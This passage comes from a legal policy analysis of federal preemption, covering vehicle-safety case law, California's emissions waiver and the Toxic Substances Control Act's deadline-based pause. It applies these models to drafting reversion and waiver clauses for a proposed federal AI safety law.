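2. The savings clause does not switch off ordinary conflict preemption. It only stops a company from using compliance as an automatic defense, so a suit that gets in the way of a federal standard can still fail.
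3. This suit did get in the way, because the Department of Transportation had wanted carmakers to have a choice.

The third step depended on the history of the standard. In the early 1970s carmakers could comply by fitting a device that kept a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. The public hated it, and in 1974 Congress forbade the department to require it. In 1984 the department feared another backlash if airbags were the only option. Airbags were expected to add about $320 to the price of a car, and they could injure children. So the department required "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupants, and let carmakers choose between airbags, automatic belts and other devices. The requirement started at 10 percent of each company's new cars and rose to 100 percent over three years. A jury verdict for Geier would have meant that carmakers had a duty to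 put airbags in every similar car at once.

The standard also provided for the department to drop the passive-restraint requirement if, by September 1, 1989, two-thirds of the states had seat-belt laws that met its criteria. The condition was easy to check because the deadline was fixed and anyone could count the states. Too few states qualified, so the requirement stayed. Breyer used the condition against Geier, writing that a duty to install airbags could have made states less likely to pass seat-belt laws. Drafters who attach conditions to a federal rule should expect companies to argue that state law interferes with those conditions too.

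The majority held that Congress had not saved suits like Geier's, but did not say that Congress lacked the power to do so. A drafter who wants injured people to be able to sue should do more than copy subsection (e). The clause could provide, for instance, that a state-law claim survives even if it obstructs the purposes of a federal rule, unless the company cannot obey both the state law and the rule. The FRONTIER Act's savings provisions contain no such language. If a federal AI rule let developers choose among several safety tests, a developer sued for skipping the most revealing one would cite *Geier*, and would have a decent argument if the agency had written that it wanted developers to use a variety of tests.

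### When the agency decides not to regulate

In July 1995, Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat and was killed by its propeller. Her husband sued Mercury Marine, which made the outboard motor, because the motor had no propeller guard. The Coast Guard, which writes federal boat standards, had considered requiring guards and decided against it. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), reprinted by FindLaw, the Supreme Court considered whether that decision prevented a jury from finding that the motor should have had one.

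After studying propeller accidents for 18 months, the Coast Guard's advisers found that guards might prevent cuts but cause more blunt injuries, would slow boats at higher speeds, and would cost too much to fit to every existing boat. In 1990 the Coast Guard agreed that the accident data did not support a rule requiring guards. The Illinois Supreme Court treated this as a federal ruling that no such rule was appropriate, and threw out the suit.

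The justices unanimously reversed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Coast Guard had found too little evidence for a national requirement, but had not decided that states should leave propellers unregulated or that guards were unsafe. Its decision left the law as it was before the study.

The ruling surprised much of the industry. Before it, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had counted nine courts that found the boat statute expressly preempted such suits. Marine Link (2002), a trade publication, warned that boat makers might now have to satisfy different standards in all 50 states. That warning was overstated because the case concerned damages suits, not state statutes, but a manufacturer that keeps losing such suits may well redesign its motors.

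Stevens left regulators a way to block such suits, because he accepted that a federal decision not to regulate can preempt state law if it amounts to an authoritative judgment that nobody should regulate the subject. Jack Park, writing for the Federalist Society, called the opinion an implicit "road map" for regulators who want to keep such questions away from juries. An agency could block state AI rules in the same way, without writing any of its own, by announcing that a practice should be left unregulated instead of saying that there is not yet enough evidence. Congress could prevent this with one sentence providing that a decision not to issue a standard has no preemptive effect.

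The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 also shows why the words "in effect" matter. It bars state standards that are "not identical to a regulation prescribed" under it, but does not specify what happens before there is a regulation. The Secretary of Transportation assumed that the clause would preempt existing state laws immediately, even with no federal standards to replace them, and exempted all of those laws the day after the President signed the Act. After the Coast Guard issued its first standards in 1972, the Secretary narrowed the exemption to subjects those standards did not cover.

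Boat owners kept their state protections because an official had the power to grant exemptions and acted quickly. Under the car statute, they would have kept those protections without anyone having to act. The FRONTIER Act has the same defect as the boat statute because its preemption clause would take effect on enactment, before the federal rules.

### Geier narrowed

After *Geier*, several courts concluded that any federal standard offering companies a choice protected them from suits over the option they chose. In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. Thanh Williamson, in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. The federal standard had required lap-and-shoulder belts in the rear seats next to the doors but let carmakers install either type in the inner rear seats. The California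 courts read *Geier* as barring the family's suit and dismissed it.

The Supreme Court revived the suit in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Justice Breyer wrote that a regulation offering manufacturers a choice preempts state law only if preserving that choice was a significant objective of the regulation. In 1984 the department had wanted a mix of restraint devices in cars. When it wrote the rear-seat rule in 1989, it thought lap-and-shoulder belts were safer and expected passengers to accept them, but it left them optional on the inner seats, mainly because of cost. If a judgment about cost were enough to preempt state law, nearly every federal minimum standard would become a maximum. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* interprets the case as limiting preemption under *Geier*.

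In 2007 the government changed the standard to require lap-and-shoulder belts in every seat, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Court says Mazda can be sued over seat-belt death*. For 18 years before that, the threat of lawsuits was the main legal pressure on carmakers to install these belts in seats where the standard did not require them.

Thomas agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning. He thought the text of the savings clause settled the matter, and he objected that the majority was searching old agency documents to find out how strongly regulators had felt about a choice they had plainly given. His complaint should worry drafters, because the airbag rule and the rear-seat rule both gave carmakers a choice, and neither a company nor an injured family could tell from the text which rule would block a suit.

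Breyer also gave weight to the government's current view of its own rule. The federal government supported the winning side in all four cases, backing the accident victims in *Myrick*, *Sprietsma* and *Williamson*, and Honda in *Geier*. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the justices had other reasons each time. Still, an agency that neglected its AI rules could tell a court that state lawsuits interfere with them, and on this record the court might well give that view weight. A reversion clause should specify how much weight, if any, the agency's view deserves once its own performance is in question.

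### What "in effect" measures

Few triggers are simpler than "in effect." It needs no annual report and usually no one to decide whether it has been met. Preemption is lifted only for the subject that lacks a federal rule, and the agency can restore it by issuing one. Applied to the FRONTIER Act, this trigger would close some of the gaps in section 9. For example, a state could require developers to report a failed safeguard for as long as no federal rule covered that kind of incident.

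The phrase "in effect" is ambiguous because a vehicle standard can become law long before companies must comply with it. NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in May 2024, but most carmakers have until September 2029 to meet it, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A newer vehicle rule, published on GovInfo, took effect on April 6, 2026, with compliance due on September 1, 2028. Section 30103 does not specify which date counts. If the earlier one does, a state loses its power years before any company must comply with the federal standard.

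An agency can also change a standard's effective date. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) postponed the effective date of changes the agency had made to the braking standard two months earlier.

An AI statute with the same wording would have this problem almost immediately. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, state framework laws could lapse for about six months, between the federal rules on safety frameworks and the first date a developer must publish a framework. Tying preemption to the date developers must comply would avoid that gap.

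Better dates would not fix the larger weakness, which is that preemption depends on whether a federal standard exists. A weak or unenforced federal standard displaces state standards as completely as a strict one. The car statute partly makes up for this by letting states enforce identical standards and leaving juries free to demand more. But it gives no remedy to a state legislature that thinks the federal standard is too weak or out of date. If the appeals court had upheld Standard 121 in 1978 and NHTSA had then never tested a single truck, the standard would still have been in effect, and Georgia could not have required trucks to stop in a shorter distance.

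## California's vehicle emissions waiver

Emissions law gives California more room to set stricter standards than car safety law gives any state. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission limits for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for California unless it finds one of three defects in the state's plans. Other states may then copy California's standards, so carmakers face at most two sets.

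The arrangement ran for four decades without much trouble. Since 2007, California has lost or regained part of its power under every president.

### How sections 209 and 177 work

Congress first gave the federal government power over new-car emissions in 1965, according to the National Academies. California was already working on the problem and, according to Holland & Knight (2025), was the first state to set tailpipe standards. When Congress preempted state standards in 1967, it made an exception for California. Section 209 of the Clean Air Act now contains both the ban and the exception.

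Subsection (a) of *42 USC 7543* forbids states to "adopt or attempt to enforce any standard" on emissions from new vehicles, or to require an emissions inspection before a new car's first sale. Unlike the ban in the car safety statute, this one does not depend on a federal standard being in effect, so on its face it covers even pollutants for which the EPA has no standard.

Under the waiver in subsection (b), the EPA's Administrator "shall" lift the ban, after a public hearing, for any state that adopted its own emission standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had done so. The state must first determine that its standards will be at least as protective of public health as the federal ones "in the aggregate". Congress added those three words in 1977 so that California could accept a looser limit on carbon monoxide in exchange for a tighter one on nitrogen oxides, which form smog.

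The Administrator may refuse on only three grounds, which the Congressional Research Service (2008) lists:

- California's determination about protectiveness is arbitrary and capricious.
- California does not need separate standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards and their enforcement are inconsistent with section 202(a) of the Act, which gives manufacturers time to develop the technology at a reasonable cost.

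The Administrator cannot deny the waiver merely because he or she thinks the standards are unwise. But the statute sets no deadline for a decision. In December 2005, California requested a waiver to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and the agency denied it two years later.

Carmakers also get some protection, because a car that meets California's standards under a waiver counts as meeting the federal ones and never has to satisfy both.

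Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states with approved plans for cleaning up polluted areas adopt California's standards. According to the text on GovInfo, their standards must be identical to California's, and both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. These states may not cause carmakers to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal and the California versions. In 2019, 13 states and the District of Columbia had adopted all or part of California's rules, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California & the Waiver*. Mindock (2026), in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, puts the number at 17 states.

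### Five presidencies

The EPA granted California at least 53 waivers between 1967 and early 2008, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The total has since passed 100, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*. The serious disputes began when California moved from smog to greenhouse gases and electric cars.

| Date | President | What happened |
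|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | George W. Bush | EPA announces that it will refuse a waiver for greenhouse gas limits, and does so formally in March 2008 |
| 2009 | Obama | EPA reverses the refusal and grants the waiver |
| 2013 | Obama | EPA grants a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars, a package that includes electric-car sales targets |
| 2019 | Trump | EPA withdraws the greenhouse gas and electric-car parts of that waiver |
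| March 2022 | Biden | EPA restores them |
| December 2024 | Biden | EPA grants a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II |
| June 2025 | Trump | Congress and the President cancel that waiver and two others |
| June 2026 | Trump | EPA asks Congress to cancel four more |

The 2008 refusal was the first time the EPA had denied a waiver request outright, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. It was also the first time the agency had relied on "compelling and extraordinary conditions". The Administrator reasoned that climate change is a global problem, so California's need was no more extraordinary than anyone else's. The agency used that reasoning again in 2019 and also argued that federal fuel-economy law displaced California's rules.

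Section 209 provides for granting and refusing waivers but does not mention withdrawing them. The Air Resources Board argued in 2019 that this omission made sense, because governments and manufacturers rely on a waiver for years after the EPA grants it. The EPA withdrew one that year anyway, and the administration changed before the courts settled whether it had the authority to do so.

### The 2025 resolutions

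In 2025 the administration tried a faster route, the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by passing a joint resolution that the president signs. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Afterwards the agency may not issue a rule "in substantially the same form" unless a new law permits it.

The EPA sent three California waivers to Congress as rules in February 2025. The Senate voted 51 to 44 on May 22 to cancel the waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II, and President Trump signed the resolutions canceling all three on June 12. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) explains that Advanced Clean Cars II would have required electric vehicles to make up 35 percent of new-car sales in 2026 and 100 percent in 2035. The second waiver covered similar targets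 for trucks. The third allowed tighter limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines, so Congress also blocked the kind of ordinary smog rule that the waiver was created to allow.

California then issued emergency rules to bring back its earlier standards, which Pillsbury describes as a response to uncertainty among manufacturers and fleet operators. Those standards depended on older waivers. In June 2026 the EPA sent four older waivers to Congress, including the 2009 greenhouse gas waiver and the original Advanced Clean Cars waiver.

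By then the EPA had repealed the federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. Guillén (2026) reported in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* that if Congress also cancelled these waivers, carmakers would face no federal or state tailpipe standards for greenhouse gases. The federal government would then have stopped regulating these emissions while still preventing California from doing so, which is the situation a reversion clause is supposed to prevent.

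### Is a waiver a rule?

The Congressional Review Act applies to rules, not orders. An agency generally makes a rule when it sets policy for the future and an order when it decides a particular case, such as an application for a license. In 2023 GAO examined the EPA's restoration of the Advanced Clean Cars waiver and concluded that it was an order. GAO added that even if it were a rule, the Act would not cover it because it applied only to a particular party. In March 2025 GAO's *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency's Submission of Notices of Decision* reached the same conclusion about the three waivers then before Congress. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed, but the Senate voted to disapprove the waivers anyway.

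Lawyers on the other side pointed out in the Yale Journal on Regulation that GAO's 2025 letter was not a formal decision and bound neither Congress nor the parliamentarian. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *California v. United States* argues that Congress was right to treat the waivers as rules because their effects are nationwide. This argument has some merit, since Section 177 turns a decision about one state into a standard for a large part of the car market.

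Still, California has the better reading. Only California applies for the waiver, and the EPA decides on the facts of that application. The EPA itself had said for decades that waivers were not rules. Legal Planet's *Congress Lacks the Power to Overturn California's Car Waiver* (2025) warns that if Congress ignores the Act's limits, a Democratic majority could use the Act against orders that authorize gas pipelines.

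California could be right about the definition and still lose. Both chambers passed the resolutions and the President signed them, so a court might treat them as valid statutes even if Congress used the wrong procedure.

### The lawsuits

California and ten other states sued on the day the President signed the resolutions. They argue that the EPA exceeded its authority by relabeling the waivers, that Congress broke its own statute, and that singling out California violated the Tenth Amendment and the separation of powers. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025) quotes the government's response in a filing: "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law."

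Judge Haywood Gilliam heard the government's motion to dismiss in Oakland on February 19, 2026. A Justice Department lawyer argued that Congress could plainly have passed a law overriding California's standards, and asked why disapproving the waivers should be any different. Gilliam saw "some irregularity" in the process, but told California's lawyer that no court had ever struck down a statute on her Tenth Amendment theory. *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (Vadum, 2026) reports that the judge expected the appeals courts to make the final decision.

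In July the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on which trade groups could join the case. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* lists no decision on the motion to dismiss, and the case was still pending in early November.

California sued sooner over the next group of waivers, filing in Washington, D.C., in June 2026, before Congress had voted. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to undo its reclassification of the waivers as rules while the case continued. The government relied on a clause in the Congressional Review Act that bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act. Howell replied that this reading would let an agency relabel any license or personnel decision as a rule, send it to Congress, and escape review altogether. She also called it "Orwellian doublethink"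 for the EPA to tell Congress that the waivers were rules while telling her that it had not reclassified anything.

Ann Carlson, a UCLA law professor, thinks the reasoning could influence the Oakland case but not decide it. In Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers*, she notes that Howell only had to restrain an agency, while Gilliam would have to set aside an act of Congress.

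The administration appealed on September 15. On November 4, Majority Leader John Thune and other Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn Howell's ruling, arguing that she had interfered with the Senate's control of its own rules. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure on the four waivers. For now, California has lost three waivers and kept the four older ones.

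### Who may sue over a waiver

Eight days after the President signed the resolutions, the Supreme Court decided *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), a challenge by fuel producers to the EPA's 2022 restoration of the earlier waiver. California's standards did not regulate the producers, who nonetheless expected to sell less gasoline as carmakers sold more electric cars.

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show that the challenged action harms it and that a win would probably help. The appeals court had dismissed the suit because the fuel companies had not shown that carmakers would make more gasoline cars if the waiver were struck down. Carmakers might have switched to electric cars by then for their own reasons.

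The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Writing for the majority, Justice Brett Kavanaugh relied on ordinary economics. California wrote the rules to reduce the use of liquid fuel, so removing them would probably increase fuel sales, and even a small increase was enough. He also questioned why California would defend the rules so strongly if they didn't affect the market. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the dispute was likely to disappear, since the new administration was expected to drop the waiver, and that the ruling would add to the impression that wealthy interests get an easier hearing. The Court did not decide whether the waiver was lawful.

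As with California's waiver, a drafter should expect suppliers, as well as the regulated companies, to challenge every AI waiver. A chipmaker or cloud company could argue that a state limit on large training runs cuts its sales, even if the limit applied only to developers.

### A waiver for AI

The waiver's main attraction is that it caps the number of different sets of rules. If the FRONTIER Act let one state seek a waiver from section 9 and let others copy that state's rules word for word, a developer would have two sets of rules to follow. If the Act also borrowed the Clean Air Act's rule on compliance, meeting the stricter set would satisfy both.

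The "in the aggregate" test would suit AI law well. California's law has looser incident deadlines than the FRONTIER Act, but it requires safety frameworks from some companies that the Act would exempt. An official comparing the two laws line by line would have to reject California's, but might accept it after comparing them as a whole.

Industry complains that even two standards are expensive. *Daimler Truck North America LLC*, a ruling in a truck maker's suit against California, quotes the company's description of "two distinct sets of emissions standards", each with its own regulator. The cost depends a good deal on the kind of rule. A carmaker can meet a pollution limit by designing one cleaner car and selling it everywhere, but to meet a sales target for electric cars it has to persuade a set share of buyers in each state to choose one.

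Reversals also burden carmakers, which plan models years ahead. The same electric-car rules were in force in 2018, gone in 2020 and back in 2022. The companies responded in different ways. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW made a deal with California in 2019 to follow a compromise standard nationwide, while Toyota and General Motors lobbied for the 2025 cancellation.

AI rules on reports and audits are more like the pollution limit, since a developer can write one thorough report and send it to both the state and federal governments. Rules on training would be harder to confine to one state. A carmaker can ship a different version to California, but a developer that trains one model for the whole country would have to train it under the stricter rule or withhold it from California.

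The argument for letting California set its own standards is that some government has to adopt new rules first. California required on-board systems that detect failing emission controls in the 1980s, and a federal requirement followed in the 1990s. A National Academies committee reviewed the arrangement in 2006 and judged that California's separate standards had been good for air quality overall. Similarly, the sponsors of the June 2026 draft openly based their federal AI rules on state ones.

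But those came from three states. If only California could seek a waiver, New York and Illinois could only have copied SB 53. The Clean Air Act's limit on the number of rules also limits which states may experiment.

Congress would also have to choose which state to favor. In 1967 a cutoff date was enough, because only California had standards. An AI cutoff of October 1, 2025, just after California enacted SB 53, would again favor California, and New York and Illinois would fight it. President Trump objected to such treatment when he signed the 2025 resolutions, writing that the Constitution does not allow "one State special status". A federal appeals court had rejected a similar claim by Ohio and other states in 2024. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting any state apply and allowing only one stricter set of rules at a time.

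Congress would need to rewrite the second ground for refusal for an AI law. The EPA used "compelling and extraordinary conditions" against California because greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever they come from. An AI catastrophe would not be a local problem either. If Congress copied that phrase, an official hostile to state regulation could refuse every AI waiver with a respectable argument.

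The larger weakness is that a waiver depends on who is president and not on how well the federal government enforces its own rules. The EPA must grant a sound application even when federal enforcement is excellent, and an EPA that has stopped enforcing can still try to revoke the waiver.

Congress could draft a national AI safety law to protect state waivers better. The law could give the agency six months to answer a waiver request, with silence counting as approval. It could make each waiver last five years and forbid withdrawal before then. It could also provide that a waiver is not a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so opponents would need to pass ordinary legislation, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (Barczewski, Kynett and Peterson, 2025) describes one such bill, the 2025 Stop CARB Act, which would repeal California's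 waiver power outright.

A reversion clause for AI needs the same protection. If an official found that federal enforcement was inadequate and that power should return to the states, a later administration could call the finding a rule and send it to Congress, which could cancel it by simple majorities. The ban on reissuing a rule in substantially the same form might then block a similar finding the following year, however bad enforcement had become. An automatic trigger, such as a missed statutory deadline, is safer because it leaves no agency decision for Congress to cancel.

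## Chemicals law: state power returns when the EPA misses a deadline

Under federal chemicals law, states may not add restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA evaluates it, but they may do so if the agency misses its statutory deadline. This doesn't require a finding that the EPA performed badly, so a later administration has no finding to withdraw.

The provision is section 18 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law on industrial and consumer chemicals that Congress overhauled in 2016. Michal Freedhoff helped negotiate the overhaul and later ran the EPA's chemicals office. In Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026), she recalls that manufacturers supported the overhaul largely to avoid a patchwork of state laws. They accepted stronger federal oversight in return, much as AI developers would under the FRONTIER Act.

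### How the pause works

Once the EPA designates a chemical as a high-priority substance, it has three years to evaluate the chemical's risks and may extend this deadline by up to six months. Within six months of the designation, it must publish the final scope of the evaluation, which lists the uses, exposures and hazards the agency will study.

Under 15 U.S.C. § 2617, "pause preemption" begins when the EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation of a chemical. During the pause, states and cities may not establish new restrictions on the chemical that fall within that scope, but they may keep enforcing existing ones. The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or the deadline passes, whichever comes first.

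If the EPA's evaluation finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, lasting preemption begins with that determination. If it finds an unreasonable risk, the EPA must propose a rule within one year and issue a final one within two. States may add restrictions until the rule takes effect. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, from the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, puts this second period for state action at two to three years. In practice it has often been longer.

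Lasting preemption goes further than the pause because states also may not "continue to enforce" existing restrictions. A state that restricts a chemical while the EPA is late can therefore lose that restriction once the agency acts. But preemption covers only the uses and hazards in the EPA's final action. If a federal rule covered a solvent in dry cleaning but not in glue, states could still regulate its use in glue.

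Section 18 also preempts some state testing and notification requirements. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2022) counts five kinds of preemption in total.

### The timeline for 1,2-dichloroethane

Manufacturers use 1,2-dichloroethane mostly to make vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC plastic. The EPA designated it high-priority in December 2019, along with 19 other chemicals.

| Date | Event | Could states add restrictions? |
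|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | EPA designates the chemical, and the three-year limit starts | Yes |
| August 2020 | EPA publishes the final scope | No |
| December 2022, or June 2023 with the extension | The deadline passes without an evaluation | Yes, from that date |
| September 2023 | Environmental groups sue over the delay | Yes |
| Late 2024 | A court-approved settlement sets a new date | Yes |
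| May 5, 2026 | EPA publishes the final evaluation and finds an unreasonable risk | Yes |
| May 5, 2027 | Proposed rule due | Yes |
| May 2028 | Final rule due | Yes, until the rule takes effect |

The pause lasted less than three years, and the states have now had their power back for longer than the pause lasted. They will keep it until at least 2028 unless the EPA finishes its rule early, which would be unusual for the agency.

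The settlement gave the EPA more time but did not restart the pause, because section 18 refers to the deadline in the statute. If the clause had referred to whatever deadline currently bound the agency, the EPA could have recovered its exclusive power by agreeing to a later date.

According to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), the evaluation found unreasonable risks to workers in 15 uses of the chemical, but none to consumers, the general population or the environment.

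### State laws and lawsuits that survive

Congress protected older state laws with two cutoff dates. States may continue to enforce any restriction on a specific chemical that they imposed before April 22, 2016. They may also take any action under a state law that was in effect on August 31, 2003, including writing a new regulation today. EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* adopts this reading, which favors states such as California, whose Proposition 65 has required warnings about cancer-causing chemicals since the 1980s.

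States also keep most of their power over air, water and waste. They may require companies to do reporting or monitoring that the EPA does not require, and they may adopt and enforce requirements identical to federal ones.

The Act's savings clause is much stronger than the one in the car safety statute. Nothing in the Act preempts a suit for injury, death or property damage based on negligence, product liability or "any other legal theory of liability", and an EPA evaluation cannot settle such a case for either side. Alexis Geier lost her case against Honda on the argument that it obstructed a federal agency's purposes. That argument would have had little chance against this wording.

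### Chemicals that never had a pause

The pause applies only to chemicals that the EPA designates as high-priority. It does not apply to the first ten chemicals the agency evaluated after the 2016 amendments, or to evaluations that manufacturers request.

Evaluations requested by manufacturers don't block state action, so a company can't hold off a state ban for years by asking the EPA to study the chemical. One such evaluation covers D4, an ingredient of silicones. The EPA published a draft in September 2025 and may put chemicals with court-approved deadlines first, but states can act on D4 in the meantime.

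A manufacturer can still gain a lot from requesting a risk evaluation. If the EPA concludes that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, that finding brings the same lasting preemption as it would for any other chemical.

The agency describes its reading of section 18 as preliminary, and it does not decide disputes over whether a particular state law is preempted. Companies and states have to take those to court.

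### When the EPA does not answer a waiver request

A state that wants to act during the pause can apply for a waiver. The EPA must grant it if the state's concern is based on peer-reviewed science and the restriction would not unduly burden interstate commerce or violate federal law. The EPA must also grant a waiver if the state passed a law or proposed a rule before the agency published the scope and within 18 months after it began considering the chemical for high priority.

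The EPA has 110 days to decide on a state's waiver application. If it misses that deadline, the application is automatically approved ten days later, and the waiver lasts until the EPA publishes its evaluation.

A state's waiver is safer from lawsuits if the EPA misses the deadline than if it approves the application. Congress specified that automatic approval is not a final agency action and that courts may not review it. If the EPA had approved the same application on day 109, an opponent would have had 60 days to challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.

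The EPA "may" waive lasting preemption, but only if the state shows compelling conditions and good science. The agency has 180 days to decide. If it is late, the waiver does not take effect automatically, so the state remains preempted and would have to sue over the delay.

Section 18 also requires the EPA to grant waivers from lasting preemption by rule, so Congress could cancel one by simple majorities without opponents first having to argue that it is a rule. Opponents of California's emissions waivers had to make that argument.

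### How late the EPA has been

The EPA missed the statutory deadline for all 20 chemicals it designated in December 2019, and the pause has expired for all of them (Freedhoff, Karakitsos and colleagues, 2025, *TSCA Roundup*). The table counts the delay from June 2023, the latest date the statute allowed. The dates come from *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the program at the end of June 2026.

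| Chemical | Final evaluation | Months late |
|---|---|---|
| TCEP, a flame retardant | September 2024 | 15 |
| Formaldehyde | December 2024 | 18 |
| 1,1-dichloroethane | June 2025 | 24 |
| 1,3-butadiene and five phthalates, used to soften plastic | December 2025 | 30 |
| 1,2-dichloroethane | May 2026 | 35 |
| The other ten | Due December 31, 2026 | 42, if the EPA meets that date |

By the end of June the EPA had published complete drafts for only three of the last ten.

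The rules that should follow the evaluations have taken even longer. The EPA finished evaluating 1-bromopropane, a solvent, in August 2020, so a final rule was due in August 2022, but the agency had not issued one almost four years later. It evaluated HBCD, another flame retardant, in September 2020 and had not even proposed a rule by mid-2026. In all, the agency still had to propose rules for 14 chemicals.

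States also benefit when the EPA is late at the start of the process. The EPA designated five more chemicals in December 2024, including vinyl chloride, and was due to publish final scopes for them by June 2025. A year after that deadline, it had published one draft. The pause cannot begin until the EPA publishes a final scope, but the time limit for the evaluation has been running since the designation. If the EPA published a final scope at the end of 2026, the pause for that chemical would last only a year, or 18 months with the extension.

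The missing scopes have also delayed the agency's fee income. The manufacturers of each chemical together owe about $4.3 million for its evaluation, and the first half is due within 180 days after the final scope. The EPA's authority to collect these fees was to expire on September 30, 2026, but four weeks earlier President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended it (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

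### What the states and the courts did

Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that the EPA's missed deadline has opened more than a dozen chemicals to state regulation, but that few states have written comparable rules for them.

Section 18 itself may be part of the reason. A state would have to study the chemical, write a restriction and defend it, knowing that a federal rule could displace it a few years later. EWG, an advocacy group that campaigns against toxic chemicals, argues in *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026) that the threat of preemption leads some states not to act at all. States have been willing to restrict chemicals in general. Washington, for example, recently banned five classes of chemicals across ten categories of product. But states have been less interested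 in taking over regulation of the chemicals on the EPA's own list.

The lapse of the pause did not speed up the EPA's work, either. Environmental groups sued in September 2023, months after the last possible deadline. The suits led to two consent decrees (settlements that a court approves and can enforce) in late 2024, which set dates from 2024 to 2026 for the overdue evaluations. The EPA met the 2024 dates after getting one decree amended. It had to complete 11 evaluations during 2026 and had finished one by the end of June.

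The decrees have been imperfect, but the EPA has now published half of the 20 evaluations, the first of them a year after the suits began. The lawsuits probably sped up the agency more than the return of state power did.

Another suit followed in April 2026, over a rule on asbestos still present in older buildings and products. The proposed rule had been due in December 2025. Two months after the suit, the EPA said it would propose the rule by June 3, 2027, citing its statutory power to extend deadlines for rules. An agency that can extend its own deadline after missing it can easily avoid a trigger tied to a date. Congress limited that risk in section 18 by capping the extension for evaluations at six months.

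### Proposals to change the law in 2025 and 2026

The main proposals for a new chemicals law would not change the wording of section 18. Of these, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), which Republicans released in January, could affect the section most.

Lasting preemption of state restrictions can now begin without a federal rule only if the EPA determines that a chemical "does not present an unreasonable risk". Section 18 of the Act sets this condition by referring to section 6(i)(1). The House draft would delete the quoted words, so section 6(i)(1) would cover any risk determination the agency made. Read literally, the amended law would start lasting preemption when the EPA found a chemical dangerous, before it had written a rule. For 1-bromopropane, that would have meant almost six years in which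 neither the states nor the federal government restricted the solvent under these powers.

The drafters may have had another purpose, such as letting companies challenge a finding of risk in court without waiting for the rule. A state could also point to the heading in section 18, which refers to chemicals "found not to present an unreasonable risk or restricted", but it should not have to rely on a heading. If the sponsors do not want this result, they can prevent it with one sentence.

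EWG's broader objection is that the draft would push the EPA toward weaker evaluations, and a weak evaluation that finds no unreasonable risk displaces state law just as a good one does. This is correct but incomplete, because the draft would also narrow the uses that the EPA must consider, and states remain free to regulate the uses the agency leaves out.

The Senate's February draft is mostly about new chemicals. At a hearing before the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, said it was meant to improve the EPA's review of them. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, criticizes the draft for neglecting existing chemicals and preemption while state restrictions multiply. A separate Senate bill, introduced in April, would give the EPA more to do in each evaluation. Unless the bill also gave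 the agency more staff, evaluations would probably finish even later, and states would keep their power for longer.

The EPA can also change the effect of section 18 without Congress. A 2024 rule requires the agency to make a single finding for each chemical, covering all the uses it studied. The agency proposed amending that rule in September 2025. If it returned to separate findings for each use, as its rules once allowed, it could declare one use safe and immediately preempt state restrictions on that use, before issuing a rule on the dangerous uses.

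Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks lawmakers might renew the EPA's fee authority before the current Congress ends but probably will not change the rest of the Act. Democrats, who were unenthusiastic about both drafts, will control the House and Senate from January 2027.

### What a deadline can measure

The trigger in section 18 has worked as Congress wrote it. The pause ended for 20 chemicals without a lawsuit, a finding or an application from any state, and the EPA's own summary of the law lists a missed deadline as one way for the pause to end. A company could dispute the dates, but only over when the agency designated a chemical and whether it had published a document. Each deadline affects only one chemical, so a late evaluation of formaldehyde does not reopen the whole chemical market to state regulation. The same simplicity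 would make calendar triggers attractive in an AI law.

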